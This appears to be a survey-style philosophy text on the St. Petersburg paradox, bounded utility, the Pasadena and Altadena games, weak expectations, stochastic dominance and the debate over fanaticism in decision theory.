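The axioms of decision theory also support bounded utility. According to the continuity axiom, if option B is at least as good as option A, and option C is at least as good as B, then there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Suppose A is $1, B is $2 and C is $101, and a person cares only about expected money. A 1% chance of C, with A otherwise, is worth 0.01 × $101 + 0.99 × $1 = $2, the same as B. If C is $1,000,001, a one-in-a-million chance makes the gamble equal to B. If C has infinite value, no chance does, because any positive chance makes the gamble better than $2 and a zero chance leaves the person with $1. The axiom therefore excludes options of infinite value. Since unbounded utility would allow games of infinite value, as Menger showed, utility must be bounded.

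This argument requires the axiom to cover gambles with infinitely many possible prizes. If it covers only gambles with finitely many, utility can be unbounded, because none of those gambles has an infinite expected value. Some other axioms also allow unbounded utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, replaces the usual requirement with a condition he calls truncation-continuity, which removes the need for a bound. His theory can then handle normal distributions, which have no largest or smallest value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) describes another way to avoid the bound, which is to keep the axiom but allow infinitesimal probabilities, smaller than any ordinary positive number. A suitable infinitesimal chance of an infinite prize could then be exactly as good as $2.

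Hájek offers an argument that a person who violates continuity is irrational. Someone who gives the St. Petersburg game infinite value will pay a million dollars to play it, and will just as readily pay a million for one chance in a trillion of playing it. The seller can keep lowering that chance and she will still pay, even when she is almost certain to lose her money. This looks like a fault in her valuations. But Hájek also thinks that continuity is less compelling than an axiom such as transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Continuity seems to be assumed mainly so that ordinary numbers can represent preferences. Russell and Isaacs share this doubt and reject continuity as a requirement of rationality.

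Bounds on utility would also create a problem in Jeffrey's theory, which derives a person's probabilities from her preferences. Hájek explains that her preferences determine a single set of probabilities only if her utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. If rationality required bounded utility, no rational person's preferences could determine her probabilities exactly.

### Looking for independent support

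Arrow justified the bound by saying that the theory needs it to avoid the St. Petersburg paradox. That is a weak reason to believe that utility is bounded, since any assumption that blocked the paradox would have the same support. Russell and Isaacs review the other arguments for bounds and find them "generally underwhelming." Some authors say that real people have bounded utility, but a theory of rationality should also apply to people whose utility is unbounded. Others appeal to the intuition that it is foolish to pay a great deal for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Russell and Isaacs distrust such intuitions because people respond poorly to large numbers. In one well-known experiment, people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000.

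They do, however, give an independent argument against the preferences that produce the St. Petersburg paradox. Their character Lin owns a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger in another town offers her $100 plus a ticket to a second, independent game in exchange for it. The trip costs $50, so Lin expects to be $50 better off and goes. On the stranger's doorstep she learns that the second ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite amount, so she refuses $116 for it. She has spent $50 and still has the ticket she started with, as she would have whatever the second ticket had won.

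Lin loses money because of the kind of reversal Hacking describes. Before the trip she prefers to trade, but given any particular result of the second game, she prefers not to. This could not happen if her utility were bounded, because her own ticket would have a finite value and she would accept the trade if the other ticket had won enough.

Some philosophers do not think such a loss proves Lin irrational. Discussing a similar sequence of choices, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that each choice can be reasonable when it is made, and that the person suffers only because she cannot control what she will do later. Russell and Isaacs reply that the same excuse would cover people who violate Savage's ordinary sure-thing principle in finite cases, where most decision theorists do not accept it. Their argument is better than Arrow's because it applies a standard that decision theorists already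 use for ordinary gambles.

But it supports only a restriction weaker than a bound on utility, which Russell and Isaacs call Limitedness. Limitedness excludes any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline, such as the prizes in the St. Petersburg game. A person can satisfy Limitedness and still value one thing infinitely more than another. In their example, someone prefers any increase in her chance of visiting an aquarium, however small, to any increase in her chance of visiting a park. Her preferences violate continuity, but they don't expose her to losses like Lin's.

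Neither Limitedness nor a bound on utility prevents the reversal in de Finetti's example, where no prize exceeds $1. Russell and Isaacs's extended sure-thing principle doesn't exclude the reversal either, because it covers only partitions whose cells all have positive probability, and every cell here has probability zero.

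## The view that the games are sound and the theory is incomplete

Other philosophers treat the games as sound and look for principles to add to expected value. They can accept a very high price for the St. Petersburg game. Their harder task is to compare gambles whose expected values are infinite or undefined.

### Why the game could be worth any finite price

In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2006) defend the high price without adding up an infinite series. Suppose the house calls off the St. Petersburg game and pays nothing if heads has not come up by toss *N*. This shortened game has an expected value of *N* dollars, because only the first *N* lines of the table remain. The full game pays the same if heads comes up by toss *N* and more if it comes up later. By dominance, the full game is worth at least *N* dollars, whatever *N* is. A price of $100 is acceptable because even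 the 101-toss version is worth $101.

The argument applies expected value only to gambles with finitely many prizes. Anyone who thinks $100 is too much to pay, but accepts dominance, must deny that the 101-toss game is worth $101. Many people would deny it without hesitation. Some of Cox and colleagues' subjects refused even the nine-toss game, and the top prize in the 101-toss game is about $2.5 × 10^30. So the dispute is about long odds, and would remain if every game were finite.

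In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Russell and Isaacs argue that if the St. Petersburg game is worth more than every finite price, nothing could be exactly the right price. Something worth more than every finite sum, such as true love, would be too much, because the game always pays a finite sum. *Evaluating the Infinite* responds by using infinite numbers of different sizes. If ω is one such number, the game is worth about log₂ ω, and a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much. Ordinary expected value assigns both the same infinite value.

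### The Pasadena and Altadena games

In *Vexing expectations*, Nover and Hájek (2004) introduced the Pasadena game, which has no expected value at all. A fair coin is tossed until it first lands heads, on toss *n*. The player wins 2^n/*n* dollars if *n* is odd and pays 2^n/*n* dollars if *n* is even.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
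| 1 | 1/2 | +$2.00 | +1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$2.00 | −1/2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +$2.67 | +1/3 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4.00 | −1/4 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +$6.40 | +1/5 | 0.783 |
| 6 | 1/64 | −$10.67 | −1/6 | 0.617 |

The running total approaches ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693. But suppose we follow each gain with two losses:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

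Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …. Each term is half the corresponding term of the original series, so the total is half of ln 2, although every gain and loss still appears exactly once. Other orders can give any total. To reach 100, we add gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it falls below, and so on. We can always cross 100 again because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses.

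Nover and Hájek see no reason to prefer one order of addition to another, even though the order of the tosses may seem natural. They imagine the prizes written on a stack of cards, which someone drops and picks up in a different order without changing the game. Baker (2007), in *Putting Expectations in Order*, replies that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, but he offers an "Alternating St. Petersburg Game" that remains a problem even if we restrict the order. If, as the name suggests, every second St. Petersburg prize becomes a loss, the running total alternates between $1 and $0 and never settles.

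Hacking's problem is about how we group the possibilities, and Nover and Hájek's is about the order in which we add them. But the Pasadena game also produces Hacking's reversal, because its gains and its losses each add up to infinity. If we put tosses 1 and 2 in one cell, 3 and 4 in the next, and so on, playing is better than declining in every cell. We can instead put toss 1 with tosses 2, 4, 6 and 8, toss 3 with the even tosses from 10 to 18, toss 5 with those from 20 to 28, and so on. The losses then outweigh the gain in every cell, so declining is better.

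The philosopher Mark Colyvan argues that the question of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill posed. Hájek and Nover disagree and suggest that further axioms about preference might settle the game's value.

The Altadena game strengthens their case. It pays $1 more than Pasadena whatever happens, so it is better. But it has no expected value either, and Terrence Fine proved that the standard axioms allow a person to value Pasadena more highly. This is better evidence of a gap in the theory than reluctance to pay $25, because it relies on a certain loss of $1 rather than on intuitions about enormous prizes.

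### Relative expectation

Colyvan's repair is to compare two gambles outcome by outcome. If they pay *a*₁, *a*₂, … and *b*₁, *b*₂, … in outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, the relative expectation of the first over the second is

*p*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *p*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + …

The Altadena game pays $1 more than the Pasadena game on every outcome, so its relative expectation over Pasadena is $1. The method can also compare games when neither dominates the other. Suppose a game pays $1 more than the St. Petersburg game, except that it pays $1 less if the first heads comes on toss 100. Its relative expectation over St. Petersburg is still almost exactly $1.

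The differences must still have a definite sum. If the alternative to Pasadena is not playing, the differences are just the Pasadena prizes, and the total again depends on their order. The comparison between switching and keeping in Broome's envelope game fails for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another failure, which Martin Peterson found. One game includes a free St. Petersburg game as a bonus if heads first comes on toss 2, and the other includes it if heads first comes on toss 3. The earlier bonus is twice as likely and so clearly better, but the calculation gives infinity minus infinity.

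### Weak expectations

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, tries to value a single game by the average result of many. If a player decides in advance to play a fixed, large number of Pasadena games, her average payoff will very probably be close to ln 2 dollars, or 69 cents. Easwaran calls this the weak expectation. A number μ is the weak expectation of a game if, for any positive margin, the probability that the average payoff of *n* games differs from μ by more than that margin approaches zero as *n* grows.

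An ordinary expected value also guarantees that the average in a single endless series of games settles down. In the Pasadena game the average never settles, because with probability 1 it eventually rises above any given amount and also falls below any given amount. A player who could stop at will would wait for a favourable average, so the number of games has to be fixed beforehand.

Weak expectations put Altadena at $1.69, a dollar above Pasadena, as they should. They give no finite price for the St. Petersburg game, whose typical average keeps rising. They do not help with Broome's envelope game either. A weak expectation exists only if large results are rare enough that *x* times the probability of a result at least as large as *x* approaches zero as *x* grows. For the Pasadena game and *x* = 2^n/*n*, this product is 2/*n*, which approaches zero. In the envelope game, switching gains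 or loses at least 2^n dollars with probability (2/3)^n, so the product is (4/3)^n, which grows.

Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that Easwaran's method ignores improbable results arbitrarily. Suppose the average of some large number of games has only a one-in-a-million chance of being more than a cent away from 69 cents. Someone who settles on 69 cents ignores that chance. She could equally ignore only the worst results, up to one chance in a million. Her possible losses would then have a limit but her gains would not, and the expected value would be infinite. If she ignored only the best results, it would be minus infinity.

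Sprenger and Heesen defend the figure of 69 cents by assuming that utility is bounded. Let *v* be a person's utility function, which must be bounded, continuous and always increasing with money, and let *S*ₙ be her total winnings from *n* games with weak expectation μ. The price she would put on the average win is *v*⁻¹(E[*v*(*S*ₙ/*n*)]), the sum of money whose utility equals the expected utility of the average. They prove that this price approaches μ as *n* grows.

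The proof depends on utility being bounded. Suppose utility lies between −1 and 1, and the average is close to 69 cents with probability 0.999. The remaining results can change the expected utility by at most 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, whereas without a bound they could change it by any amount. People with different utility functions will therefore come to agree about the average of many Pasadena games, but may still disagree about a single game. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, also doubts that the long run can settle the value of a single play. He describes a modified Pasadena game whose weak expectation may be a very poor measure of that value.

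### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a weaker rule than maximizing expected value. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a higher chance of reaching some level. The rule forbids choosing a gamble only if another available gamble dominates it.

Altadena dominates Pasadena, but neither envelope in Broome's game dominates the other, because both offer the same chance of every amount. The reversal between partitions has no effect because the rule doesn't compare expected values within cells. The rule also permits either paying $25 for the St. Petersburg game or refusing. The game usually pays less than $25 but could pay more, so neither option dominates. The same holds at every finite price above $2.

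Taken alone, the rule is too permissive, since it would let someone prefer a sure $1 to a 99% chance of a million dollars. Tarsney answers that people are usually uncertain about much else that matters to them. Someone investing for retirement, for instance, cares about her total wealth and does not know what her other assets will be worth. If this background uncertainty is wide compared with the prizes, an option's effect on her chance of ending up above any given total is roughly proportional to its expected gain. The option with the higher expected value can then become dominant. This is less likely when its advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. The rule can therefore require her to take ordinary good bets while often leaving her free to decline the St. Petersburg game.

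### From high prices to fanaticism

The first hundred lines of the St. Petersburg table add up to $100 of expected value. Anyone who uses expected value to justify a higher price is relying on prizes from toss 101 onwards, and the chance of getting that far is 2^−100, about 8 in 10^31. Fanaticism is the view that such trades are right in general, meaning that for any sure finite good and any tiny probability, some finite prize is large enough to make that chance of winning it better than the sure good.

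It follows directly from unbounded expected utility. If the sure good has utility *v* and the chance of winning is ε, there is a possible prize with utility *V* greater than *v*/ε, and an ε chance of that prize has a higher expected utility than the sure good. For example, one chance in a trillion of a prize worth more than 100 trillion units is better than 100 units for certain. If no prize could be worth more than 1,000 units, one chance in a trillion of winning would never be worth more than a billionth of a unit. The derivation uses a single finite prize, so banning games with infinite expected value would not prevent it.

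Later readers connect Hacking's paper to fanaticism, which his abstract does not mention. Sprenger and Heesen cite his $25 remark just after arguing that unbounded utility would lead a rational person to give up a long and happy life for one chance in 10^100 of something better.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue that every way of avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999.

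| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10^22 |

Each trade looks excellent, but together they exchange a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. One can accept the result, which is fanaticism, or deny that preferences must be transitive. The remaining option is to hold that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a slight fall in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.

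They describe several unwelcome consequences of the timidity that bounded utility leads to. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life is close to the limit of value, and a coin toss decides between that and an hour of misery. Someone with bounded utility may refuse to raise the good outcome to 10^80 years if the misery would also last one second longer. A bound on the total value of the world also makes present choices depend on distant events. If other galaxies have contained enough happiness to bring the total near the limit, ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value.

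A bound also doesn't prevent all long shots. In a society whose past was almost certainly wonderful, total value is near the limit, so a modest benefit for everyone adds little. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if historians have concealed a terrible past, could be the better choice. These objections are serious for a theory of how good the world is, but they are much weaker against a bound on what money is worth to one person, which is all a buyer needs to refuse the original game.

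### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to follow Nicolaus Bernoulli and treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 ignores his chance of dying within a day, which is about that size. With this threshold, only the first 13 lines of the St. Petersburg table count, so the game is worth $13.

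The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a modern version. He argues that no practical rule can demand infinite precision, so people may ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some positive threshold, and this threshold can differ between gambles. Wilkinson (2022) points out in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that this proposal has two readings. On the reading Smith prefers, the threshold for a gamble with finitely many outcomes lies below the smallest of their probabilities. This deals with the St. Petersburg and Pasadena games but does not rule out fanaticism, since a fanatical gamble has only two outcomes. The other reading, which sets a single threshold for all gambles, would rule it out.

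A single threshold creates other problems. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, so a threshold would rule out every order, though one must occur. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by discounting only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, and using those extremes to break ties. Even so, if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any sure good. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is also no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

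Smith's principle also permits people to ignore small probabilities but does not require them to, so someone who accepts it can still pay a fortune for the St. Petersburg game.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's reply

Wilkinson defends fanaticism as a view about moral value. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on speculative physics research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He admits that choosing the research seems absurd, but he distrusts intuitions about such small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

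One of Wilkinson's arguments is that if one gamble is at least as good as another, multiplying every payoff in both by the same positive number should not reverse the ranking. Bounded utility violates this rule. With the utility function *w*/(*w* + 1,000,000), a 60% chance of $2 is better than a sure $1, but a 60% chance of $2 billion is worse than a sure $1 billion. This reversal is sensible for money, because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. Wilkinson thinks it makes no sense for lives, because the millionth life saved is worth as much as the first.

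He considers his argument about the ancient Indus Valley the strongest. If fanaticism is false, some long shot is no better than a safe option, however large its prize. The argument adds to both options the unknown value of everything that happened in the Indus Valley, which the choice cannot affect. For some kinds of very wide uncertainty about that value, the long shot stochastically dominates the safe option, so it must be better. The chooser then has to prefer the long shot while knowing that if research revealed the exact value, whatever it was, she would again judge the long shot no better. As in Hacking's problem, the verdict in every cell conflicts with the overall verdict.

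But fanatics face the same kind of conflict. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic can construct, with large enough prizes, a game that resembles the St. Petersburg game and is better than each of its own outcomes. Two independent copies therefore produce the same reversal as Chalmers's two St. Petersburg games. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) concludes that the general principle behind Wilkinson's argument is inconsistent with fanaticism.

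Russell finds a similar conflict involving the principle that distant events we cannot affect should not change how we rank our options. Suppose only the number of happy lives matters. Lottery W creates 2^n happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss *n*. Lotteries X and Y also depend on a separate "bonus" coin.

| Lottery | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2^n | 2^n |
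| X | 1 | 2 × 2^n − 1 |
| Y | 2 × 2^n − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2 × 2^n | 2 × 2^n |

X gives a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on, always one life fewer than W gives with the same probability. Y gives the same chances as X, so W stochastically dominates both. If distant events made no difference, W here and W again in a far galaxy would be better than X here and Y there. Yet the two combinations create the same number of lives in every case.

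Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false. Restricted versions of the principles still support it, and Wilkinson argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that Russell's objections do not defeat a closely related argument. But fanaticism loses much of the advantage Wilkinson claimed for it, because the conflicts mean that fanatics also have to give up the principles in their general form.

Russell and Isaacs's case of Lin, who pays for a trip to make a trade and then refuses to trade, also counts against fanaticism. For any prize, a fanatic can find another so good that a 50% chance of it is better than the first prize, which makes the new prize more than twice as good. Repeating this step produces the endless doubling that Russell and Isaacs's principle of Limitedness excludes.

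Fanaticism also extends to infinite prizes, because if a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that a fanatic would in practice have to spend her life pursuing small differences in the probability of infinite value, since she can never be certain that it is impossible. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a defence for a related case, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet. They argue that other possible muggers might reward her just as richly for keeping the wallet, much as critics of Pascal's wager appeal to the many possible gods. Barrett replies to the same defence in the infinite case that it would be suspiciously convenient if such possibilities always cancelled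 exactly. With infinite value at stake, any imbalance would decide what she should do.
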